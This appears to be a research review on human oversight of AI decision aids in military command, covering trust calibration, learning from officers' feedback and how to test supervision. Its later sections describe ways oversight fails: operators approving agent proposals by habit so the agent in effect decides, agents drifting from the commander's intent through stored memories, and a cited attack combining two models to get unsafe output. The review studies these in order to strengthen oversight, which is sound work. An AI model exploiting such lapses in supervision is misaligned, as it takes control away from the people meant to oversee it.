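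The officer with 60 recommendations mainly needs to know in which situations the model does badly. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that may show this. It learns from experts' decisions, and a second model looks for patterns in its errors to predict how reliable it will be in a given situation. So far the researchers have tested only people working without the system. Thirty-five participants classified ships with about 81% accuracy, and when they were wrong they usually chose a less threatening category, so there is room for the system to help.

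### Explanations and transparency

In this research, transparency means showing an aid's goal, the factors in its reasoning and the predicted outcome if the operator accepts its advice. Much of the case for transparency in military planning comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle with the help of a software agent, which offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, made the agent's advice wrong.

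Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. The task probably suited explanations well, because when the agent was wrong about something its reasoning left out, an operator who could see that reasoning had a good chance of noticing what was missing.

Operators' preferences are a poor guide to which displays help them. In a related interface study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better when the display showed uncertainty but found that display less usable. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that trust rose with transparency up to a point, but also showing uncertainty did not raise it further.

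The 2024 student experiment also tested transparency by making the aid's limits easier to see. In the detailed version, bar charts showed how the aid had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect it. A symbol marked each condition the aid had taken into account, such as rain, and was missing if the aid had overlooked that condition.

Students with the detailed display accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the screen showed the evidence against it. The paper also cites work by Bhaskara and others in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

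This could happen with the infrared weapon that planning software chose without allowing for cloud. The software's explanation might be that the weapon can reach the target in time, that its warhead suits the vehicle and that the aircraft carrying it is nearby. An officer who checked each statement would find it true and become more confident in a plan that will fail. To catch the mistake, the officer would have to think of the weather, which the explanation omits.

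A language model's explanation is also generated text, so it may not describe how the model reached its answer. It can also make checking seem unnecessary. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, one participant who saw the step-by-step display did no checking because the tool had already summarised the key information. The paper also cites research by He and others in which showing people a language model's workflow made them more critical but increased their mental load and did not improve the results.

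A fixed list of conditions might work better than a free-form explanation, because it would include an entry such as "cloud over target: no data" even if the software didn't take weather into account. The 2024 experiment didn't test such a list; students had to notice for themselves what its display left out.

Software can also show the problem without recommending a solution. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an older study of aircraft icing, 27 pilots flew with no aid, with a display of the aircraft's condition, or with a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. For the infrared weapon, a forecast beside the target might be safer than a longer argument for the chosen weapon.

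Explanations don't necessarily slow people down, but people still need time to use them. Tatasciore and Loft found that transparency improved decisions but did not make up for a shorter deadline. Letting operators choose the level of transparency does not seem to help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found no gain in accuracy over a fixed setting.

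### Asking for the operator's judgement first

If an officer forms an opinion before seeing the model's advice, the advice cannot anchor that opinion. The officer can then look more closely wherever the two disagree. Forming an opinion first reduced over-reliance in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, and the slower assistant's delay may have helped Baker and colleagues' participants in the same way.

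People who answer first and then see an AI's advice can still give final answers that are less accurate than the AI's. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, reanalysed records from an experiment in which 21 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, diagnosed lesions before and after seeing an AI system's opinion. The doctors were right about 80% of the time before seeing it and 85% after, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In another experiment, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Their final answers were right about 64% of the time, against 70% for the AI. These records don't show how accurate people would have been if they had seen the advice first.

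The method also adds time: people under time pressure in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment took 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they answered first. At that rate, 60 recommendations would take an extra 14 minutes. If over-reliance fell by 15 percentage points, as it did for those participants, the officer would catch about 0.9 more of the six errors. Spending the 14 minutes on three-minute checks in the foggy area would catch about as many, but checks chosen at random would catch only about 0.4. Asking for an independent judgement is therefore a sensible use of time mainly when nobody knows where the model is weak.

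A warship's crew with 15 seconds to stop an automatic gun doesn't have time to form an opinion, wait for the software's and compare the two. Planners who write their own plans first lose the speed they wanted from the software. They could more quickly write down what would rule a plan out, such as cloud over the target, before they open the software's list. This would keep their judgment partly independent of the software, though none of these experiments tested it.

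### Prompts that respond to the operator

Operators soon stop noticing a constant warning, so some researchers want software to intervene only when trust appears misplaced. Okamura and Yamada observe in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* that many studies have examined continuous transparency, but few have asked how to detect or correct poor trust calibration.

Telling people to be careful is the simplest intervention, but it has done little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managing uncrewed vehicles received a message when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages, which left participants to work out what to check, did not improve their decisions, but greater transparency did.

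Henrique and Santos propose software that learns whose opinion to follow in which circumstances. Their method is a contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who doesn't know what each machine pays has to divide plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In the contextual version, the gambler also sees some facts before each play, and the best machine depends on those facts.

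In their system, each "machine" is a possible answer. The facts include the features of the case, the person's opinion and the AI's opinion. The algorithm estimates which answer is best and marks as trustworthy any opinion that matches it. When the outcome arrives, it updates its estimates. One version scores each answer like this:

score = expected reward + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose that in fog the model identifies a vehicle as a tank and an analyst disagrees. The algorithm has chosen "tank" in 20 such cases and was right in 8, so the expected reward is 0.40. It has chosen "not a tank" in 5 and was right in 3, so the expected reward is 0.60. If the algorithm treats each combination of facts separately, the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tries, or 0.22 for "tank" and 0.45 for "not a tank". Adding the bonus to the expected reward gives scores of 0.62 and 1.05,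 so the screen would show advice to follow the analyst.

The bonus makes the algorithm try answers on which it has little data. This is reasonable with slot machines, but on a targeting staff it could mean advising an officer to follow a less proven opinion partly to see what happens.

Henrique and Santos tested the method by replaying decisions from three earlier experiments and report that it earned 10 to 38% more reward. For the bowel lesions, the best algorithm was right about 96% of the time, much more often than either the doctors or the AI. But the 8,619 diagnoses covered at most 504 lesions, so each lesion appeared about 17 times on average. The algorithm may have partly learned the answers to recurring cases, which would not help a commander facing a new one.

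The result is even less convincing for another dataset, in which people estimated the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release. The best algorithm earned exactly the same total in all 100 runs, although the researchers shuffled the cases each time. This suggests that it gave every defendant the same answer. If about 68% of the defendants kept to the terms, it could have earned that total by rating everyone at 0% risk. The scoring rule rewarded this, but it would not help a judge decide whose opinion to trust.

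A different type of algorithm was best in each dataset, and in every dataset at least one type scored below the people it was meant to guide. The researchers did not show the marks to anyone making a decision, so operators might ignore them or follow them too readily. The method also needs the operator's own opinion as an input, which takes the extra time described above.

Its main obstacle in command is poor feedback. Henrique and Santos assume that the reward for each decision can be observed immediately and accurately, though they accept that it often can't. As with the river crossing, a commander rarely learns how the rejected plan would have gone, and the result of the chosen plan also depends on luck and the enemy.

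Wrong feedback may be worse than none. If a strike destroys a school that the database lists as a military compound, an automatic damage assessment could record a success. The algorithm would then assign more confidence to the outdated record. A headquarters could more safely use an algorithm that learns from feedback for frequent, reversible identifications that somebody independently confirms within hours.

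### CRiDiT

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that continually compares a person's trust with the system's trustworthiness, each scored from 0 to 1. The trust score depends mostly on whether the person accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on their ratings. A researcher secretly injected faults and corrections, and the software used a record of these to update the trustworthiness score. The software displayed a warning when the two scores differed by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task.

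Fifteen people used the software for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 recorded steps. When the software judged that a person trusted it too much, it displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." The warning alone left the person's trust score unchanged in 21 of 26 cases. Corrections narrowed the gap between actual and warranted trust in all six cases of excessive trust, while explanations that added context did so in only one of four.

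Corrections succeeded partly because of the scoring, since every recorded correction raised the chatbot's trustworthiness score, whatever the person thought. The initial score was also faulty. Ding and colleagues set it at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, so all 15 people appeared to trust the chatbot too little before they had used it.

The thresholds were so low that 103 of the 144 steps called for an intervention. At that rate, an officer who received 60 recommendations an hour would also get about 43 prompts. Ding and colleagues describe the study as examining their software, not its users. It is most useful as a warning to a headquarters that wants to display a trust gauge, because a general test score is a poor guide to how the model performs in fog.

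### Training with a system's failures

Instruction before an operation takes no time during the decision. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told some participants in advance which features of a situation an aid used to recommend how ships should avoid a collision. These participants followed its advice more and performed better. Staff could likewise be told beforehand that their weapon-planning software has no weather data, rather than having to learn this from an explanation during an attack.

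Practising with failures goes further, because operators experience wrong recommendations themselves. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had encountered some of the aid's rare failures in training later checked more information before accepting its advice. This is encouraging, but the study was small and measured behaviour soon after training, not after months with a reliable system.

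Feedback alone may not be enough to make a detailed display useful. The students in the 2024 experiment had a 20-minute introduction and 20 practice missions without the aid. They then learned after each of 200 missions whether the aid had been right, but the detailed display did not help them reject more of the aid's mistakes. The aid's confidence labels were assigned to missions at random within fixed proportions, so students could not learn to predict them from the conditions of the mission.

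Exercises should therefore include the model's known weak points, not just random errors. An officer who finds that five of the 20 recommendations made in fog were wrong has a reason to check such cases first next time. If the instructors scatter the same errors at random, the officer learns only to be more suspicious of every recommendation, including the 54 that were right.

Such knowledge can become outdated. Richard and colleagues point out that operators' reliance can be calibrated only against a defined performance baseline. An agent that builds up memories may behave differently from the one the staff trained with, even if nobody has announced an update. Its weak points would need to be tested again, and the staff would then need to practise with it again.

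### What each remedy offers for the time it takes

| Remedy | Evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure or label | Helped pilots when low-confidence advice was usually wrong; no overall gain when it was usually right | Little to read, but people spend longer on doubtful cases |
| Uncertainty by step or word | Changed how often people checked or agreed, but not their accuracy | No reliable difference |
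| Explanation of the advice | Fairly good evidence that people accept more right advice; much weaker evidence that they reject more wrong advice | No extra time in several experiments, but does not make up for a very short deadline |
| Own judgement first | Reduced over-reliance, though people could still do worse than the AI alone | 14 seconds more per puzzle under time pressure; far longer for a plan |
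| Warning to check | Little or no effect | Seconds, plus any check that follows |
| Contextual bandit | Higher scores on old records, some of them doubtful; no live test | Time for the operator's own opinion, plus prompt and accurate outcomes |
| Instruction and practice with failures | Promising results in simple simulations | Preparation beforehand, none during the decision |

For now, a staff with limited time would probably do best to find out where the model fails, teach operators about those conditions and mark them on the screen. Explanations are worth adding if they help operators accept good advice faster, but they do little to stop operators from accepting bad advice.

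An experiment could test whether confidence figures and explanations help serving officers who all have the same total time to review a set of recommendations. One group would see no confidence figures, a second would see accurate figures for each situation, a third would see the same figures shuffled among the recommendations, and a fourth would see explanations. If the accurate figures worked no better than the shuffled ones, officers would be reacting to the presence of a number rather than its value.

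A remedy would succeed if officers rejected more wrong advice without rejecting much more right advice. Testing this would take about 95 wrong recommendations per group, as in the test of time pressure. At six wrong recommendations an hour, the four groups together would need about 63 hours of work, or just over three hours for each of 20 officers.

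## Do operators' corrections improve the model?

A correction can improve a model's later plans only if the officer corrects the actual fault. This is fairly easy when the fault is visible, as when a route crosses open ground, but much harder when the officer knows only that the operation went badly.

### Which decision caused the failure?

Suppose a division reaches its river crossing six hours late. The staff chose the route, start time, order of march and fuel stops, partly using recommendations from different models. Working out how much each choice contributed to the delay is a credit-assignment problem. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a game's final score doesn't show which moves earned it. A poor rating for the whole operation would count against all four choices, including the good ones.

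Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people handle this problem in a naval game. Each of 26 participants divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI model advised on defence and another on attack. A game lasted up to seven minutes. Players made one decision each minute and had 30 seconds to make it. Each aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes, so a player who launched all five at once had none left for later.

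Each participant played two practice games and then six more. Sixteen played a medium, an easy and a hard game, in that order, twice. The other ten played their first hard game before their first easy one. The models were well trained in the medium and hard games and poorly trained in the easy ones, so the study can't separate the effect of a poorly trained model from that of an easy game. Half the participants also saw a confidence score with each recommendation, but Parakh and Feigh pooled all the groups, so their results don't show whether the scores helped.

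They classified each game by whether the player had used the aircraft mostly for attack, mostly for defence, or for a balance of the two. They split the balanced games into three types by how the player launched defenders, ranging from late and gradually to immediately and together. A sixth category covered erratic play, such as sending defenders when no enemy was near. For balanced games, they also recorded whether the player attacked early or late.

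Players scored best when they launched defenders late and gradually. The defence model recommended nearly the opposite. The attack model recommended attacking early, but the timing of the attack mattered less, according to Parakh and Feigh. A player who followed both models and lost should therefore mainly have overruled the defence model.

After bad games, players who had concentrated on attack, or had launched defenders immediately, often changed strategy, while those who had concentrated on defence mostly kept to it. Players generally changed strategy less after good games. Heavy defeats made players more cautious than big wins did, but smaller wins and defeats produced no clear difference. Players with a balanced strategy tended not to adopt the late, gradual defence that would have helped them most. Many kept their defence as it was and delayed their attack instead. Parakh and Feigh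 conclude that people often blamed the wrong adviser.

The paper's statistics don't establish this. In its broader analysis of attack timing, the published coefficients imply that 16 of 24 games with an early attack ended badly, compared with 6 of 23 with a late attack. Testing whether timing and result were related in those 47 games gives a statistic of 8.01, the same figure that the paper presents as evidence about switching. The analysis therefore seems to include players who kept their timing as well as those who changed it. The higher rate of bad results after early attacks also suggests that players who delayed their attack may have been correcting a real weakness, although harder games could explain both the timing and the defeats.

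Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in how people played. They had also asked players about each adviser after every game but did not analyse the answers. The participants were all video-game players under 40, and neither model learned from the participants. The finding that heavy defeats made people more cautious is better supported, though the test treated several games by one person as independent. Misplaced blame is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence of how common it is.

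The way a system presents its advisers may also affect whom people blame. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), participants watched two AI agents make a mistake in a sorting task. Eight of 12 people blamed one agent when the agents had separate bodies, while 8 of 12 blamed both when the agents shared a body. A second task showed no significant difference. If a headquarters combines several models behind one chat window, operators might likewise complain about "the AI" without identifying the faulty model.

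### Feedback from busy people

People who rate a model usually have other work to do. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual reality experiment at the German Aerospace Center in which 44 people sorted crates while judging whether a robot kept enough distance from others. The software asked one group for a rating after every third delivery, and the other group gave ratings whenever they chose.

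The prompted group gave about nine ratings each, 93% of them positive. The unprompted group gave about five each, 78% of them positive, and their ratings matched much more closely how safe they said they had felt. The two groups reported similar workloads. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a task, which may have encouraged approval. Still, the result suggests that a planning system that prompts operators for a rating after every order could collect more feedback but learn less from it. The researchers had to exclude four people who never gave any feedback, so waiting for people to volunteer it also has a drawback.

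Fatigue also reduces checking. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people to repair faulty plans for groups of AI agents, in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted output that merely looked plausible, so their later approvals would make poor training data.

There is little direct evidence that workload makes feedback less accurate. *RLTHF* (2025) attributes wrong labels in two public datasets partly to the labellers' heavy workload, but does not measure that workload. Reversing the 20 to 25% of labels that a model flagged as wrong raised the resulting language models' scores from 51.0 to 55.7 on one dataset and from 59.4 to 60.2 on the other. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 robot studies and cite only two for measuring whether people's feedback was correct. Researchers more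 often counted how much feedback people gave.

### What wrong judgements cost

If p is the chance that an officer correctly judges which of two plans is better, the number of comparisons a model needs grows roughly as:

1 / (2p − 1)²

Right and wrong judgements partly cancel out. When p is 0.9, 100 judgements contain 90 right and 10 wrong, a net 80 in the right direction. When p is 0.6, the net is only 20, so the signal is a quarter as strong. Because random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgements, making up for the weaker signal takes about 16 times as many judgements.

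| Chance of a right judgement | Net right judgements per 100 | Comparisons needed, relative to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives an error bound of this form for a method of training language models on people's preferences. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) gives a similar rule for repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer.

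If 100 comparisons are enough at an accuracy of 0.9 and each takes three minutes, an officer needs five hours. At 0.6, the officer needs 1,600 comparisons, or 80 hours, to teach the model the same lesson. Accuracy within a real staff could plausibly span much of this range. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people's error rates ran from 12% to 37%. By the formula, the least accurate person would need to make more than eight times as many comparisons as the most accurate.

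A model can learn from very noisy data if it has enough of it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), learning followed much the same trend when about a third of 300,000 comparison labels were wrong. But 20 officers each making 20 comparisons an hour would need 750 hours to produce 300,000 labels.

The formula also assumes that errors are random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead treats the chance of an error as depending on what people are judging. Suppose officers judge 90% of plans for clear weather correctly but only 40% of plans for fog. Most of their judgements about fog plans are then wrong, so collecting more of them will only reinforce the wrong preference in the model.

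### When officers disagree

Several officers can average out one another's random mistakes if they want the same thing. Chhan and colleagues, at the Army Research Laboratory, simulated groups of 7 to 15 people comparing a robot's movements. Their method estimates each person's accuracy from the pattern of agreement in the group and gives more weight to the more accurate people. It labelled the comparisons more accurately than a majority vote in about 90% of the groups, usually by no more than four percentage points.

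The method could also detect a minority with a different aim. In another simulation, 11 users wanted a robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high, and the weights separated the two groups. However, every user had to answer every question, and the method assumes that people's mistakes are independent. Officers who have heard the same briefing, or who defer to the same colonel, may all make the same mistake.

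*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes the need for every expert to answer the same questions. The software learns a trust value for each expert. It follows the choices of experts with positive values, largely ignores those of experts with values near zero, and reverses those of experts with negative values. But the data fit equally well if every trust value and the whole reward function change sign. The method therefore needs most of the experts to be reliable, or the model may learn the opposite of what the commander wants. When most experts were reliable, the method found the right sign in about 99% of simulated settings.

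This could be dangerous when a staff includes specialists. An engineer who keeps objecting to bridges that everyone else likes could receive a negative trust value, and the software would then count each objection as support for the bridge.

Votes also don't show how much each voter would gain or lose. Suppose that in one operation a faster plan would prevent three infantry casualties but cause one in the supply column. In another, it would prevent one infantry casualty but cause three in the supply column. If each officer votes for the plan that is better for their own unit, the votes are the same in both operations, but the faster plan reduces total casualties only in the first. Chen and colleagues prove that no number of votes can distinguish the two cases if each voter always picks the option that is better for them. The software, or another officer, has to ask how much each side would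 gain or lose.

### What remains when the staff changes

To preserve knowledge when staff rotate, Madison and colleagues propose using annotated maps, recordings of planning sessions and written after-action reviews, in which a unit examines what happened and why. They warn that these records will contain the shifting views and biases of many people.

The Navy researchers Michael and colleagues describe a model adapted to one analyst and a central model that combines the work of several. The individual model suits its analyst, but a successor must start again or inherit the first analyst's habits. The central model remains in use when an analyst leaves, but it can also retain a lesson after the people who understood it have gone.

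Corrections often lack the information a successor would need. Of the 178 text messages in the study by He and colleagues, 169 told the model what to do instead of describing what was wrong. An instruction such as "avoid the northern bridge" is little use to a new officer who doesn't know whether the bridge was weak or the enemy was watching it. A headquarters would do better to store the reason, the conditions and a review date with each correction. Software that weights people by their record also has no basis for weighting a newly arrived expert.

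### Should the model keep learning in service?

In the interactive systems that Michael and colleagues describe, the model learns from each correction immediately and can train more thoroughly when the analyst goes off duty. Immediate learning suits a task such as tracing a shoreline, where the analyst can see the right answer, but it is riskier for plans. If an officer is right 60% of the time, four of every ten updates will move the model in the wrong direction, and the staff may act on the altered model before later feedback cancels the error. The altered model also determines which plans officers see and judge next, so a mistake can affect the feedback that might have corrected it.

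A frozen model keeps its weights until engineers release a new version. Its weak points stay the same until then, so operators can learn them. But it will also repeat a known mistake, and an enemy who discovers the mistake can exploit it.

For most planning, a compromise looks better than either extreme. Urgent facts, such as a destroyed bridge, can go into a text memory at once. Engineers can collect the other corrections, check them for conflicts, train a separate copy of the model on them and retest it before release. The model then adapts somewhat more slowly, which would matter most when the enemy changed tactics within days.

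### Corrections that need less guesswork

Advocates of steering can reply that most of these difficulties concern ratings and comparisons, and that operators can also guide a model by setting constraints. An officer can forbid tanks on a bridge that cannot carry them without knowing why the last operation failed. Constraints don't depend on credit assignment, though they can still be wrong or out of date.

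An officer who edits a plan also shows which part is wrong, and can do so before the outcome is known. Two instructions about what particular units should do improved COA-GPT's plans, although the researchers had chosen the instructions in advance. Participants in the study by He and colleagues felt that direct edits matched their intentions more closely than text did, but text took less mental effort.

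Even a correct instruction can fail if a language model has to carry it out. In a study by He and colleagues, a model received deliberately damaged plans and instructions that would repair them. On mathematical tasks, 84% of the revised plans led to the right answer when the model rewrote the whole plan, compared with 55% when it saw and rewrote only the part that needed changing. When the instruction was to add a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%. Software that applies an officer's edit exactly avoids this problem, but the officer then has to get the details right.

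After-action reviews address credit assignment most directly, because the staff has time to compare records and hear from people who saw different parts of the operation. However, reviewers who know the result may condemn a sound decision that was unlucky. Researchers could also use a simulator to change one decision at a time. If a player lost the naval game by four points, they could replay it with a later defence and the original attack, then with the original defence and a later attack. A large improvement in only one replay would show which change mattered. For a real operation, the answer would depend on how well the simulator predicted the enemy's response.

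The reply is convincing for constraints and for edits to the plan on the screen, but less so for lasting improvement, because someone still has to decide which later plans an edit should affect. Madison and colleagues propose using reviews as data but do not test whether a model trained on them plans better.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give one of two advisory models a known defect, such as always launching defenders too early. Serving officers would use both models in simulated missions, some with tight deadlines. After each failure, one group would rate the plan, a second would edit it and give a reason, and a third would hold a review with replays. All three groups would have the same total time. Researchers would record how often each group identified the defective model. Distinguishing a 60% identification rate from an 80% rate would take about 80 failures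 per group, or more if the same officers kept making the same mistakes.

Engineers would then train a separate copy of the defective model on each group's feedback. They would compare each copy with the frozen original on new missions, with officers who had not taken part in the training. A copy that did better only on the old missions would have learned only those cases. If a copy trained on edits or reviews also did better on the new missions, the advocates would have good evidence that a staff's corrections can help its successors. If the copy trained on ratings did worse than the original, a headquarters would have reason to stop training models on its officers' ratings.

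## Can human supervision be tested before and after fielding?

Even a model that learns from officers' corrections will make errors, and armed forces promise that a person will catch them. Testing that promise means checking whether a particular operator, using a particular system at a particular tempo, notices errors and acts before they do harm. An officer who finds every error in a quiet classroom may miss most of them when reviewing 60 recommendations an hour.

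In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding standards. Under the first, the person only has to take over when the system fails. Under the second, the person has to detect the system's errors. Under the third, the person has to detect errors and leave good output unchanged, so that person and system together do better than either would alone.

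They also list preconditions for success. The overseer must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act, and have a workable action available. In the case of the infrared weapon chosen without allowing for cloud, more training won't help if the officer has no weather forecast, but it may be enough if the officer has the forecast and doesn't know the sensor's limits. A test should therefore record why errors got through as well as how many did.

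*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for auditors to check the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk civilian systems. The much cheaper way is a checklist, with which an auditor could ask whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. But overseers could meet all three conditions and still catch no errors. An auditor could instead run an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set time, and count the errors they detect. This takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply elsewhere. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

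Test results from industrial inspection are a reason to go beyond the checklist. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, reports that experienced, certified inspectors rarely achieve a pass rate above 50% on their first attempt at a realistic flaw-detection test.

### Claims, evidence and the argument that joins them

Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim states what must be true, for example that watch officers catch at least 90% of serious errors in time when handling up to 20 plans an hour. The evidence might be results from an exercise. The argument explains why those results apply to the real headquarters, where the software, the errors and the officers' fatigue may differ from those in the exercise.

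Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is the weak part when the system is an AI agent. They screened 26 documents on military testing, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, all of which hold less well for AI agents.

| What established tests assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | Agents assemble new actions as they work |
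| Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | Agents can gain tools and subagents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on the last, so early differences can grow |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour without a new software version |
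| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities and may drift from the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents interpret one another's output, so some faults appear only in combination |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Opaque, changing and fast systems are harder to follow and leave less time |

The first assumption fails in one of their examples. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas and to reassign the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" might try only the harmless one. For the seventh assumption, they cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests, but an attacker who combined the models got unsafe output 43% of the time.

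Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from documents and from the known properties of agents, without testing a command system. Classified programmes may have better methods. The review is good evidence of gaps in the published case for such systems, but it doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe.

### The watch officer and the routine approval

Two of the scenarios concern supervision directly. In the first, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group that each new watch officer inherits. The agent stores its own inferences alongside the observations without marking which is which. Suppose radar loses a ship at two in the morning and the agent infers that it kept heading north. At six, the relieving officer sees a ship to the north in the picture and cannot tell that nobody has detected it for four hours. The software version hasn't changed,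 so nothing prompts a new test. A test that began with an empty memory would not have produced the problem.

In the second scenario, an agent continually proposes tasks for units across a theatre of war. The number of proposals each officer has to review depends on the agent's output, not the size of the staff, so officers have the least time when the fighting is heaviest. The approval rate rises both as the agent improves and as approval becomes a habit. Once officers approve almost everything, the agent is in effect making the decisions.

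Richard and colleagues call supervision the largest gap they found, but they do not assess methods for closing it. Such methods have to test people and the system together, which requires human experiments outside the documents they reviewed. Richard and colleagues would also measure the system's own performance first, as the baseline for judging operators' reliance on it. This order is sensible, but it leaves the promised human oversight untested in the meantime.

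### Measures of supervision

Researchers in other fields have proposed measures that a headquarters could adapt. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality and speed of intervention, mental load and recovery, instead of checking that an approval button exists.

The rate at which officers reject recommendations is the easiest figure to collect, but a low rate could mean either that the model is good or that officers are inattentive. If a model is right 99% of the time, there is a 13% chance that 200 recommendations in a row are all right. An officer who checked them perfectly would then approve all 200, and so could an officer who read none of them. Recording the reasons for rejections helps. "A patrol reports the bridge destroyed" shows that the officer used information from outside the software, while "unsuitable", picked from a menu,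 shows very little. Setting a target for rejections would make the rate useless, because officers could meet the target by rejecting good plans.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks record how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit a proposal. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. An army with the same rule might have to treat a human-in-the-loop system as one that acts unless somebody stops it. Approval times can mislead, though, because an officer may leave a plan open while answering the telephone, and an expert may spot a fault in seconds.

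Planted errors test detection more directly, because the tester knows the right answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their earlier work. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking officers whether they are supervising well is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

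The success rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the choice of planted errors can largely determine the score. Timing may matter too. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a test with many errors close together could keep officers unusually alert.

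Realistic errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The first attempts were too easy to catch, and good errors required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A test for a planning staff might similarly leave the weather forecast out of a plan. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that also used clean copies of each paper to count false alarms. A military test needs sound plans too, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

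Time to intervene should run from the moment the problem becomes visible until the officer's action takes effect. An average can hide interventions that came too late. If a crew has 35 seconds to act, and nine interventions take 20 seconds while a tenth takes 60, the average is 24 seconds even though one intervention in ten was too late. The average also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so an inattentive crew can still have a low average.

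The number of items per person can hide a similar problem. An officer who reviews ten plans an hour for five hours and 70 in the sixth averages 20 an hour, but a test at 20 an hour is weak evidence of how well the officer would review plans in the sixth hour. A single item may also contain 40 separate unit movements.

A system's accuracy doesn't reliably show how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 60 recommendations an hour and three minutes per check, each hour's recommendations would take about 71 minutes to check for the first system and 53 for the second, so one officer could keep up with only the second.

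### Twenty-nine planted errors

Suppose a commander wants 95% confidence that an officer catches at least 90% of errors. If the officer's true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching every one of n independent planted errors would be:

0.9ⁿ

An officer whose true catch rate is 90% has about a 5.2% chance of catching 28 errors out of 28, and about a 4.7% chance of catching 29 out of 29. An officer who catches all 29 therefore meets the standard, because one whose true rate was 90% or lower would do so less than 5% of the time. A test that allows one miss needs 46 errors to support the same claim, and a test that allows two needs 61. The commander has to choose the length of the test beforehand, because extending it after each miss would make it easier to pass by luck.

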